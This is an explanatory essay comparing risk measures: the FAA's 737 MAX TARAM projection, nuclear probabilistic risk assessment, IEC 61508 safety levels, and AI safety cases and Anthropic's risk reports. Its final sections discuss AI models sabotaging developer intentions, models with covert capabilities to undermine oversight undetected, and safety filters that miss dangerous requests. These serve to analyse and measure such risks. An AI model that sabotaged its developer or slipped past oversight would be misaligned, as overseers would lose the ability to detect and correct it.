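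The FAA completed a TARAM analysis on 3 December. It projected 15.4 fatal crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected the fault, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, which investigated the crashes, reports that the projection covered a fleet of 4,800 aircraft and already allowed for the directive. The projection also assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly when MCAS activated by mistake.

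Accounts differ on how long the fleet was expected to last. The House committee gives 30 years, which means one crash about every two years, while The Columbian gives 30 to 40. A period of 45 years, allowing for ten years of production and then the draft handbook's default retirement age of 35, would mean one crash about every three years.

To compare the projection with the certification target, we need to estimate the hours flown. At an assumed 3,000 hours per aircraft per year, 4,800 aircraft would fly 432 million hours in 30 years or 648 million in 45. The projected rate is then one crash per 28 million to 42 million hours, which is 24 to 36 times the target of one per billion hours. The risk from this one fault would be about a quarter to a third of the total that the British regulators had allowed for all catastrophic system failures.

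Yet even the higher of these rates, about 3.6 in 100 million per hour, is well below the individual-risk guideline of one in 10 million, so the average flight would have looked acceptable by that measure alone. But the fleet total was 770 times the fleet guideline of 0.02.

### Why flights continued

The FAA expected Boeing to have new software ready by July 2019 and relied on pilots to prevent a crash until then. It did not intend to leave the fault uncorrected for 30 years. FlightGlobal quotes Boeing as saying its own TARAM analysis was consistent with the FAA's and that the timetable for changing MCAS followed the established process.

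The 15.4 crashes were therefore a projection for a fleet left unrepaired, and a strong reason to require a repair. They don't give the risk over the seven months before July, because most of the 4,800 aircraft did not exist yet. About 240 were in service at the time of the Lion Air crash, and 387 by the following March. Spreading the crashes evenly over 30 years would give a 26% chance of another crash in those seven months, but only by assuming a constant fleet size.

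If deliveries had continued at that pace, an average of about 400 aircraft would have been flying between December and July, for a total of about 700,000 hours at 3,000 hours each per year. The higher projected rate gives an expected 0.025 crashes over those hours, or a 2.5% chance of at least one. A lifetime total can therefore make a growing fleet's near-term risk look about ten times higher than the same assumptions imply.

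But 2.5% was still a lot of risk to accept. At about 190 deaths per crash, it meant 4.7 expected deaths. The draft handbook's guideline for preventing a second crash called for the FAA to aim to keep expected deaths below 1, and the fleet would have reached that figure within two or three months. These estimates assume the projected rate was right, and there was already reason to doubt it.

The draft handbook recommends checking an estimate against past accidents. Even if all 240 or so aircraft had been flying since the FAA certified the MAX in March 2017, they would have flown only about 1.1 million hours before the Lion Air crash. The projected rate implies 0.04 crashes in that many hours, and there had been one. A single crash could be bad luck, and pilots had received new instructions since then. But for the projection to be right, those instructions probably had to reduce the risk of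 a crash very substantially.

### The assumption about pilots

The calculation multiplies by the chance that a pilot fails to recover, so any error in that chance produces a proportional error in the projected number of crashes. If one pilot in 10 had failed instead of one in 100, the lifetime projection would have been 154 crashes, and the chance of another crash before July would have been 22%.

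There was little evidence for the figure of one in 100. FAA guidance assumed that pilots would recognise and respond to this kind of problem within four seconds. In a simulator test in 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds and described the result as catastrophic. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared this with the FAA.

The Columbian interviewed Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer who had needed a similar probability for a different TARAM analysis. The FAA pilots he consulted gave hugely varying estimates, and he settled on one in 100 as a reasonable average. He said the method "takes something that's really qualitative and makes it look quantitative". A figure such as 15.4 is far more precise than such a guess can support.

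On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. The FAA's projected rate implied about a 1% chance of another crash in the 14 weeks between the analysis and this crash. ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing’s 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* cites unofficial industry estimates that put the rate after the two crashes at roughly two per million flights. If flights lasted two hours on average, that was about one crash per million hours, nearly 30 times the higher projected rate. Two crashes are too few to measure a rate accurately, but the estimated rate was at the level where the draft handbook calls for urgent action.

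The FAA still did not ground the aircraft immediately. On 11 March, it told other countries' regulators that it had no data to act on. It completed another TARAM analysis on 12 March and grounded the MAX the next day.

### Criticism in Congress and the FAA's defence

The House committee published the December 2018 analysis at a hearing a year later. Its chairman, Peter DeFazio, said the FAA had "rolled the dice on the safety of the traveling public", according to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash*. DeFazio argued that the analysis should have led the FAA to ground the aircraft, and recalled that FAA officials had called the first crash a "one-off".

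FAA head Stephen Dickson, who took office after both crashes, replied that the agency had believed the emergency directive was enough, according to AIAA's *FAA Administrator Dickson Testifies Before House Committee* (2019). He also told the hearing that the FAA had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash at the time. But in later written answers, quoted by the House committee, he said the FAA had known after that crash that MCAS had responded to a faulty sensor, and had decided when it issued the directive that the permanent solution would be a design change.

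The committee's final report, in September 2020, called the decision to keep flying a gamble and said the assumption about pilots grossly overestimated their ability to respond. It also criticised how the FAA had handled the analysis. Ali Bahrami, the agency's top safety official, said he was not familiar with the analysis in detail, and the FAA would not tell the committee which senior officials had known about it. Bahrami defended the reliance on pilots by saying they "are part of the system".

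The committee criticised the certification process most strongly. In December 2018, Boeing told the FAA that it had not analysed false readings from one sensor in its assessment of single and multiple failures. Boeing had considered the loss of one sensor followed by false readings from the other, but accepted that risk as "extremely improbable", the FAA's term for a one-in-a-billion failure. Boeing had also not repeated the assessment after changing MCAS during flight tests. Boeing maintained that none of this broke the rules, and an unfinished FAA review in February 2019 also found no violation. The committee concluded that if MCAS complied with the rules and still made the aircraft unsafe, the certification process was at fault. Setting a limit for each failure condition does not protect against conditions that the manufacturer omits or underestimates.

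### The reviews and what followed

In 2020, Congress ordered an independent review of TARAM. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) made 13 recommendations, although the FAA refused to discuss the 737 MAX analysis with the reviewers. The reviewers found that FAA guidance did not explain how decision-makers should account for uncertainty in TARAM results. They wanted the results to include measures of uncertainty, such as confidence intervals, as well as a single best estimate.

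The experts also recommended collecting data on how pilots, cabin crews and maintenance workers perform in a wide range of situations, and having independent reviewers check the analyses of significant incidents. They suggested the American nuclear regulator's methods as a model for more quantitative analysis. Another problem was that the FAA had only one recognised expert in TARAM and no formal training in how to do it, The Columbian reports. According to Flying magazine, the proposed deadlines for the changes were 6 to 18 months.

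In May 2023, the Department of Transportation's inspector general judged the FAA's conduct less harshly, finding that the agency's response to the crashes had been in line with its risk assessment process. But the process relied heavily on engineers' judgement, the FAA had not updated the guidance in more than a decade, and it still lacked data on how pilots react in abnormal situations. HSToday reports that the FAA accepted all seven of the inspector general's recommendations, including revising the TARAM handbook, reconsidering its numerical guidelines and documenting how the agency decides whether to ground a fleet.

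Some changes have followed. The 2024 certification guide implements Congress's instruction that manufacturers clearly document certain failures and how quickly pilots respond to them. The draft TARAM handbook, which appeared nearly three years after the National Academies' report, recommends recalculating the risk with high and low values when an input is based on judgement, particularly for human reliability. It also recommends that analysts state in words how confident they are.

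That is less than the National Academies wanted, because a high and a low result do not show how likely either is. The draft also advises against setting several inputs to their worst values at once, to avoid unrealistic scenarios. This is sensible if the inputs are uncertain for unrelated reasons. But if analysts have misunderstood the fault, they may have underestimated both how often it occurs and how badly pilots will cope with it. Varying one input at a time would then understate the risk.

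## Nuclear plants and industrial safety systems

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose methods the National Academies recommended to the FAA, states the risk of a serious accident per reactor-year. Such accidents are too rare to estimate the risk by counting them, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of pumps, valves and generators, which fail often enough to measure. This figure applies to a single reactor, and the chance of an accident somewhere in the world is hundreds of times higher.

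### From component failures to core damage

The method is called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) traces it to a 1967 proposal by F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority. The NRC published the first comprehensive PRA of nuclear power plants in 1975.

As the NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* explains, an assessor starts from an initiating event, such as a broken pipe. An event tree then follows each path the accident could take, depending on which safety systems work. For each system, a fault tree traces its failure back to the component failures that could cause it.

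In an example with invented numbers, a reactor loses its outside electricity supply once every 20 years on average. The fuel gives off heat even after shutdown, so the plant still needs power for cooling. It has two emergency generators, and either one is enough. If both fail, a pump driven by the reactor's steam can cool the core for some hours, until its batteries run out.

The fault tree for the generators has two branches: both fail separately, or one cause disables both. Each generator fails once in 100 attempts to start, and a tenth of those failures have a shared cause (a beta factor of 0.1). Probabilities multiply where several failures must coincide (an "AND gate") and, if they are small, roughly add where any one cause is enough (an "OR gate"):

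chance that both fail ≈ 0.009 × 0.009 + 0.001 ≈ 0.0011.

The event tree uses this result.

| Generators | Steam-driven pump | Power restored in time | Outcome | Frequency per million reactor-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one starts | Not needed | Not needed | Safe | About 50,000 |
| Both fail | Works (95%) | Yes (90%) | Safe | 46 |
| Both fail | Works (95%) | No (10%) | Core damage | 5.1 |
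| Both fail | Fails (5%) | Too late to help | Core damage | 2.7 |

The two paths to core damage have a combined frequency of 7.8 per million reactor-years, or about a one in 130,000 chance per reactor each year. An assessor who treated the generators as independent would get 0.7 per million, about one-eleventh of the correct figure.

Analysts repeat this for fires, floods, earthquakes and every other initiating event, then add up the frequencies of all the paths that end in core damage to get the core damage frequency. Core damage means the fuel has overheated so badly that the radioactive material it releases could harm the public if it escaped from the plant. In later stages, analysts estimate how often this material would escape and what harm it would do.

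A real assessment can include thousands or millions of paths, but it leaves out any path that nobody thought of. The 1975 study covered fire only briefly, and engineers developed detailed fire models after a serious fire that year at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Later, a French study found that the risk while a reactor is shut down or at low power could be comparable to the risk at full power.

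The method has also found dangers before they caused an accident. The 1975 study showed that small pipe breaks could add more to the risk than the large ones that engineers had designed for. Assessments of station blackout, the loss of both outside and emergency power, led the NRC to require in 1988 that plants be able to withstand a blackout for a set time.

### The American safety goals

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted its safety goals in 1986. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* records two general ones. Nuclear plants should bring individuals "no significant additional risk to life and health", and their risks to society should be comparable to or below those of competing ways to generate electricity.

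Two numerical objectives support these goals. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. If other accidents kill 5 people in 10,000 each year, the first objective allows a risk of one in 2 million a year.

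The NRC left the better-known figure, one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years, out of the final statement of its goals, though it had included the figure for core melt in a 1983 trial version. In 1990, the commissioners called it "a very useful subsidiary benchmark" for judging regulations, but declined to make such figures binding. It is useful because assessors can calculate core damage more easily than deaths.

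Neither numerical objective limits the total number of accidents or deaths. The NRC's safety advisers pointed out in 1985 that the cancer objective concerns individual risk, because it does not depend on how many people are exposed. Building a hundred new plants elsewhere would not change the risk to someone living near an existing plant, but it would greatly increase the chance of an accident somewhere.

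### One in 10,000 across the world

The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the World Today* counts 442 operable reactors, some of which are idle. If about 440 reactors each have a core damage frequency of one in 10,000 a year, then

440 × 1/10,000 = 0.044 accidents a year,

or one every 23 years on average. Over 30 years the expected number is 1.32, and the chance of at least one accident is 1 − e^(−1.32), or 73%. For a single reactor over the same period, it is 0.3%.

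"One every 23 years" is an average rather than a timetable. As Siu and colleagues explain, random accidents at a constant rate come in clusters with occasional long gaps, and 63% of the gaps are shorter than the average. An accident would be no more likely after 23 years without one than it was before.

Most American plants have estimates below the benchmark. Among 61 reactors, Siu and colleagues found core damage frequencies from about 4 to 100 in a million per reactor per year, with an average of about 50 in a million. For a fleet of roughly 100 reactors, that average gives a 5% chance of a core damage accident in ten years if nothing changes. Estimates from the mid-1990s gave 10%. Part of the drop came from plant improvements, and the rest came from changes in the models.

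If the American average applied worldwide, the 30-year chance of an accident would be 48%.

### Do past accidents refute the models?

After the 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima Dai-ichi plant, several researchers estimated core damage frequency by dividing the number of past accidents by the number of reactor-years. Siu and colleagues compare these estimates, which depend heavily on what counts as an accident.

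| Accidents counted | Number | Rate per 10,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| All events at reactors that had ever supplied a grid, including early designs | 11 | 8 |
| Fermi 1, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three Fukushima reactors | 6 | 4 |
| Chernobyl and three Fukushima reactors | 4 | 2 |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima as one accident | 3 | 2 |

All of these rates are above the benchmark and well above the American average. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) similarly compares the three to five core-damage events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years with the roughly one event expected at a rate of one per 10,000.

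By January 2026, the record had grown to 20,551 reactor-years, according to the IAEA, the international nuclear agency. At the benchmark rate of one accident per 10,000 reactor-years, about 2.1 accidents would be expected over that period. If Fukushima counts as one accident, there have been three, and the chance of three or more at that rate is 34%. If each damaged reactor counts separately, there have been five, and the chance of five or more is 6%. But the second calculation assumes that the three Fukushima reactors failed independently, when the same tsunami hit all of them. Counted by accident, the record is compatible with the benchmark rate. It fits less well with the American average of 5 in 100,000, which would give a 9% chance of three or more accidents.

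Siu and colleagues object to this kind of test because it assumes that reactors are "exchangeable", with the same design and operating conditions, and never change. Soviet and American reactors differed greatly, and operators made many changes after Three Mile Island. For these reasons, the NRC has refused to use worldwide averages to judge individual plants.

The American record alone avoids some of these differences, but it contains only one core-damage accident in about 3,840 reactor-years of the type now in use. Siu and colleagues calculate a 90% range of 1 to 80 accidents per 100,000 reactor-years. That range includes the average from the models and a rate 16 times higher, so we can't tell from this record whether the models are right.

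The objection about exchangeability is sound, but if the changes made after each accident render the earlier record irrelevant, no record of accidents could ever count against the models' estimates. Siu and colleagues accept that a large gap between the accident record and the estimates should prompt assessors to re-examine their methods. There is also reason to expect some estimates to be too low, because they leave out sabotage, some effects of ageing and unrecognised dangers. The published uncertainty ranges, which typically span a factor of ten or more, usually cover only doubts about the numbers in the model, not about the model itself.

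Counting accidents also gives little idea of the damage. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, studied 174 nuclear accidents and found that Fukushima caused nearly 60% of the total financial damage. They estimated a 50% chance that an accident would match or exceed the cost of Three Mile Island within 10 years, Chernobyl within 27 years and Fukushima within 50 years. These forecasts concern cost, so they can't be compared directly with core damage frequencies. They found that the rate of costly accidents per reactor had fallen since the 1970s.

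### Several reactors on one site

The Fukushima tsunami disabled backup power across much of the site, and the cores of three reactors melted. A core damage frequency for one reactor can account for floods, but it does not give the chance that the same flood will also destroy neighboring reactors.

If three neighbouring reactors each have a core damage frequency of one in 10,000 a year and their accidents are independent, the chance that all three suffer core damage in the same year is one in a trillion. If instead a tenth of each reactor's risk comes from events that would damage all three, that chance is one in 100,000, ten million times higher. The chance of at least one accident falls only slightly, from 3 in 10,000 to 2.8 in 10,000, and each reactor's core damage frequency stays the same.

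An accident at three reactors can release more radioactive material than an accident at one, and the same emergency workers must deal with all three at once. Radiation from one reactor can also keep them away from another. Siu and colleagues suggest treating such accidents much as assessors already treat failures shared by several components. The NRC has since calculated the combined risk of a whole site, which its earlier assessments had not done. Its analysts looked for everything the reactors had in common before estimating how often they would fail together.

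### IEC 61508: failures per demand and per hour

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, used in chemical plants, machinery and many other industries. It assigns each safety function one of four safety integrity levels (SILs), with level 4 the strictest. For a function needed no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, the standard limits the average probability of dangerous failure per demand. For one needed more often or continuously, it limits the frequency of dangerous failures per hour. The 2010 edition gives these ranges for each level.

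| Level | Dangerous failures per demand, if seldom needed | Dangerous failures per hour, if often or constantly needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

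The columns match at about one demand a year. A year has 8,760 hours, or roughly 10,000, so a failure rate of one in 10 per demand is about one in 100,000 per hour.

Stating risk in the wrong unit can hide almost all of the exposure. A shutdown system that fails once in 5,000 demands is within SIL 3. On average, it would fail once in 5,000 years with one demand a year, but every three and a half days with one demand a minute. At the faster pace, its failure rate of 1.2% per hour would be 1,200 times the upper limit for SIL 1, the lowest level. A chatbot filter that missed one in 5,000 dangerous requests would let 200 through each day if it screened a million of them daily.

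Hourly failure rates can also mislead when a system has many copies. One failure in 100 million hours is at the strict end of SIL 3, but a million copies in constant use would together fail about 88 times a year at that rate. The level applies to one safety function in one installation and sets no limit on total failures across all installations.

The standard's failure probabilities cover only random hardware failures, such as a worn-out relay. Design mistakes and software faults are "systematic" failures, which recur whenever the same conditions do. For these, the standard requires stricter development and checking methods at higher safety integrity levels (SILs), so a developer can't show that software meets SIL 4 just by assigning it a low probability of failure.

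### Individual risk, societal risk and what is reasonably practicable

Industrial regulators also separate the risk to a person from the risk to society. Individual risk is the yearly chance that a hazard will kill a particular person, such as a worker or someone living next to a plant. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggests upper limits of one in 1,000 a year for workers and one in 10,000 a year for the public. It regards a risk below one in a million a year as broadly acceptable.

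Societal risk reflects how many people an accident could kill. Engineers show it with an F–N curve, a graph of the frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. If one plant has an accident that kills one person every ten years, and another has an accident that kills 1,000 people once in 10,000 years, both average 0.1 deaths a year. But the first plant's curve starts at once in ten years and ends at one death, while the second's stays at once in 10,000 years up to 1,000 deaths.

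Regulators can draw a limit on the same graph. The British guidance treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is above one in 5,000 a year at a single major site. Analysts often extend that point into a line on which accidents with ten times the deaths must be ten times rarer. A steeper line penalises large accidents more heavily. The NRC's safety advisers proposed such a penalty in 1980 by raising the number of early deaths to the power 1.2, so 1,000 deaths in one accident would count as about 4,000.

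Even a limit on societal risk may apply to each site separately. If 100 sites each had a one in 5,000 chance per year of an accident that killed 50 or more people, such an accident would happen somewhere every 50 years on average.

British regulators require companies to reduce risks that fall between "intolerable" and "broadly acceptable" until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A company has to adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Keeping a risk below the intolerable level is therefore not enough if a cheap improvement is available.

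That judgement depends on how many years are counted. The American advisers' 1980 proposal valued each delayed cancer death prevented at $1 million. At that value, a modification that prevents an expected 0.01 such deaths a year is worth $10,000 in its first year but $300,000 over 30 years, ignoring discounting. The number of copies also matters, particularly for software, because writing a fix for a million copies may cost little more than writing it for one. A developer who compares the cost with the risk from one copy could reject a fix that is well worth making for all of them.

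The related American principle for radiation doses, "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), is now in dispute. In July 2026, the NRC (2026) proposed replacing it with requirements centred on fixed dose limits, which would stay the same. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* reports the agency's complaint that people had interpreted the principle as requiring ever lower doses "without a reasonable stopping point". A fixed limit is easier to enforce, but once a company complies, the limit alone gives it no reason to make even cheap improvements.

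### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes a version of PRA for AI systems. Assessors look for hazards by examining different aspects of a system, then trace chains of causes forwards and backwards, much as in event trees and fault trees, to estimate the likelihood and severity of harm. They use a workbook to follow this process and record their reasoning and uncertainty.

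Some 2026 work applies parts of the same method to narrower problems. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* uses OR and AND gate logic, and Tunctürk and colleagues put measured error rates into a reliability formula.

The main objection to using probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) for AI is that AI lacks the component data that PRA relies on for reactors. Siu and colleagues concede that whole reactors are not exchangeable, but argue that components such as pumps approximately are, so analysts can use experience at many plants to estimate a failure rate for each type of component. A language model has no comparable parts with known functions and separately measured failure rates. The failure rate of the whole model changes with the wording of a request, and developers often replace the model before it has a long record.

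This objection is weaker for the safeguards around a model. A developer can measure how often a filter misses a dangerous reply and how often a human reviewer approves a harmful action, then put those rates into an event tree. But the two safeguards may fail together, since a reply subtle enough to pass the filter may well deceive the reviewer too.

Nuclear assessors also began with little data. They used expert judgement for many early estimates of how often initiating events occur, which later proved too high. This gives some support to starting with rough numbers, though the nuclear industry could correct its estimates as ordinary equipment failures accumulated. AI assessors can do the same for common failures, but not for failures that have no frequent, minor version. Even without reliable numbers, drawing the tree can reveal that several safeguards depend on the same model.

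Deliberate misuse is harder to fit into this method because an attacker, unlike a storm, looks for the weakest path through an event tree and can try again after each failure. The NRC left sabotage out of its 1983 safety goals because, according to the NRC history, there was no basis for measuring the risk.

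## AI safety cases and company risk reports

A safety case can state the risk from an AI system as a probability over a fixed period, much as a nuclear assessment does for a reactor. Anthropic's risk reports instead use ratings such as "very low", which nobody can add up across years or companies.

### A probability for each deployment window

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen define a safety case for AI as an argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting. "Unlikely" means that the estimated probability of a catastrophe during the deployment window, the period of use that the case covers, is below a threshold such as 0.1%. A catastrophe is devastation of a specified severity, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. They recommend lower thresholds for worse catastrophes.

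The probability applies to the whole "macrosystem", which consists of all the AI models that a developer wants to deploy and the software and people around them. For example, OpenAI's macrosystem would include millions of copies of GPT-4, the contractors who review flagged outputs and the procedures for changing how the models are used. Assessing a narrower system could miss most of the risk. If each of a million copies had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe, together they would reach the 0.1% threshold.

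The developer first lists the outcomes to rule out, such as the model's weights leaving the company's servers. Because a macrosystem is too large to analyse all at once, the developer then divides it into subsystems, for example a single AI agent and the filter that checks its output. The developer estimates the chance that each subsystem could cause one of those outcomes by itself, and separately considers outcomes that involve several subsystems, such as two agents that each complete half of a dangerous task. The developer can also assign a probability to each claim and combine these into an overall estimate, but this is optional.

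Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument that a developer could use. The developer could argue that its models are unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would prevent them from causing one, or that they would reliably behave well despite being able to do harm. For much more powerful systems, the developer might rely on the judgement of trustworthy AI advisers.

Heavy use weakens arguments from inability the least. A model that can't do something will still fail on the billionth attempt, although users may find ways to extend its abilities during the window. Arguments from good behaviour are much more vulnerable to heavy use. Clymer and colleagues warn of "black swans", inputs that make a model misbehave catastrophically and are too rare to show up in tests but common enough to occur in deployment.

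To extend a window, the regulator would have to reassess the system, as regulators in other industries do when they renew a certificate. Clymer and colleagues also want auditors to keep checking the safety case during the window and to withdraw approval if new evidence undermines it. Reassessment can catch a risk that has grown, but it doesn't cancel the risk from earlier windows. If each window carries a 0.1% risk, a system that gets ten extensions has a cumulative risk of about 1.1% over its eleven windows.

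The definition also doesn't specify how long a window lasts. A limit of 0.1% per window allows a risk of 0.1% a year if windows last a year, but 1.2% a year if they last a month. A developer could therefore meet the same limit more easily by asking for shorter windows, unless the regulator fixes their length or lowers the limit in proportion.

### Adding up 400 windows

If ten developers each release four models a year for ten years, and each release has its own window, there are 400 windows. With an independent 0.1% risk in each, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

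1 − 0.999^400 ≈ 33%.

All 400 safety cases would have met their limits, and no developer would have added more than about a 0.4% risk in any year.

To keep the total at 1%, the limit would have to be about 1 in 40,000 per window. A developer would probably struggle to show that the risk is this low, because the safety case itself may be wrong. If an assessor sees a 1% chance of a serious flaw in the argument, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if the flaw exists, the possibility of a flaw alone adds a risk of 1 in 10,000, four times the limit. More tests of the same kind would not reduce this risk if the flaw lies in what the tests assume.

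The 33% also assumes that the windows are independent. If they aren't, the total could be anywhere from 0.1% to 40%. For instance, developers may all rely on the same method of checking their models. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this method is unsound, in which case the risk is 1% per window, and that there is no risk if it is sound. The average risk is still 0.1% per window, but the ten-year total is about 10%, because a catastrophe is almost certain if the method is unsound.

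Windows can overlap, since developers often keep older models in service after releasing new ones. If each model stays in use for a year, the ten developers will have about 40 windows open at any time. The overlap doesn't change the total if each safety case covers only its own model's risk. But two models may cause harm together, for example if one writes code that the other runs. The total will include that risk twice if both safety cases cover it, and will omit it if the people writing each case assume the other covers it.

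Each company could make a single safety case for everything it runs in a calendar year. Ten companies would make 100 cases over ten years, and limiting the total risk of catastrophe to 1% would allow each company a risk of about 1 in 10,000 a year. The companies would still have to decide how to treat delayed harm. For example, a model could insert a hidden flaw into important software this year that causes a disaster three years later, outside the year covered by the case.

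No developer can set its own share of such a budget, because the share depends on how many other developers there are and how much risk they take. Equal shares would be simple, but they would give a small start-up the same allowance as a company with a billion users. Shares based on usage would reward companies for growing. In either case, a new developer could join only if the others accepted less risk or the total went up.

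Somebody with authority over all the developers would therefore have to divide the risk budget. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests that third parties should govern all relevant developers, deciding which of them must submit risk analyses and whether their arguments are good enough. It also calls for countries to harmonise their standards of evidence. Until then, auditors or standards bodies could review developers' arguments under voluntary agreements. Such a body could allocate a risk budget, but the policy describes it as judging each developer's argument and does not propose a limit on the total risk.

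### What Anthropic's ratings say

In October, Anthropic (2025) published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4. Sabotage here means misaligned actions (those the model takes on its own against its developer's intentions) that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes six months of work that drew on information from hundreds of people.

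Anthropic rated the risk "very low, but not completely negligible". It said it did not understand the possible routes to catastrophe well enough to agree on "a precise probabilistic estimate of risk". The rating relied on claims that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, poor at hiding what it was doing, and unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

These claims count strongly against long, secret plans that need many steps to go right. Anthropic acknowledged that they are less reassuring about harm from a single action, and that Opus 4 might still behave badly in rare situations. This weakness matters more as use grows, because a heavily used model will encounter many more rare situations than it did in testing.

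Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of February widened the scope from one group of similar models to the company's activities as a whole, including models that it used only internally. It gave separate ratings for four dangers:

| Danger | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | Very low but not negligible |
| AI that rapidly speeds up research | Very low |
| Help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible |
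| Help with new kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Low, but with substantial uncertainty |

The combined risk of any of the four kinds of catastrophe is at least as high as the highest of the four individual risks. The summary concludes that the risk is low for each danger and that Anthropic's work passes a cost-benefit test for society, but it does not combine the four ratings into a total.

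When it introduced these reports, Anthropic (2026) said they would "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the ratings don't include a probability, a period or an amount of use. The February report gives one figure, for how serious sabotage could be. Anthropic is concerned about sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by 50% or more in relative terms, which could mean from 0.2% to 0.3% or from 20% to 30%. The figure doesn't measure the chance that sabotage will happen.

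Anthropic's policy calls for a new risk report every three to six months, covering its models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. That date shows how recent the evidence is, but not how far into the future the rating applies. Readers could naturally take each rating to cover the time until the next report, which would make that interval a deployment window.

On that reading, a report every six months would produce 20 ratings in ten years. If all of them were "low", and "low" meant a 0.01% risk each time, the cumulative risk would be 0.2%. If "low" meant 1%, it would be 18%. The word could mean either, and readers differ widely in how they understand such phrases.

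The wording of the ratings has also made changes hard to interpret. In April 2026, Anthropic rated the misalignment risk from a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, "very low, but higher than for previous models". A reader can tell that the risk went up, but not whether it rose by a tenth or tenfold. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of a document about Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The summary had called the risk "low", while the main text called it "very low". In August, Anthropic raised the rating to "low", as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports.

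A rating can also be wrong because the company is mistaken about its own safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap in the filters that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, including when Anthropic published its February ratings. In its August report, Anthropic revised the February rating for chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low".

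The 133 million chats measure exposure, but calculating a failure rate also requires a count of the dangerous replies. Even if that count were zero, the failure rate could be higher among people trying to build a weapon, because contractors doing paid work are unlikely to behave like them.

### The August definition of risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out the argument about misalignment much more formally. It defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm, after safeguards, from misaligned computations by the models it covers. It mainly covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called "Model 2", as they stood on 15 July. A computation is misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Anthropic's stated principles for Claude.

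This measure is cumulative because it adds up the harm from every copy of a model and every use. If nothing else changed, doubling use would double the risk. But the total is expected harm, not the probability of a catastrophe, and it has no specified end date.

Anthropic divides the total by type of misalignment: known problems, unknown ones that appear across a wide range of situations ("pervasive"), and unknown ones that appear only in particular contexts. The risk from each type is the product of three terms:

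risk = probability that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it exists × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

The report describes these terms in words rather than numbers. It judges severe, pervasive, unnoticed misalignment "very unlikely", and any catastrophic harm from it "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. Their product is a hundred times as high if "very unlikely" means 1% as it is if it means 0.01%.

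In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the formula an "accounting identity", true by definition but of doubtful use unless somebody can measure the terms. That is too dismissive, since writing the terms out shows which judgements matter and lets critics challenge them one at a time. Mowshowitz himself challenges the third term, the share of harm that safeguards prevent. If pervasive misalignment exists and Anthropic doesn't know about it, then Anthropic's checks have missed it, so its safeguards will probably miss the resulting harm too. The share therefore has to be estimated for that situation, not for safeguards in general.

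Much of the argument also depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine Anthropic's oversight without leaving evidence. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Because they would fail together, having several of them adds little protection against that possibility.

Another part of the argument is that repetition makes detection more likely. A model that tried to cause serious harm would probably have to try many times, and Anthropic would probably notice at least one attempt. The arithmetic is the same as for cumulative risk. If Anthropic had an independent 10% chance of noticing each attempt, it would have a 99.5% chance of noticing at least one of 50.

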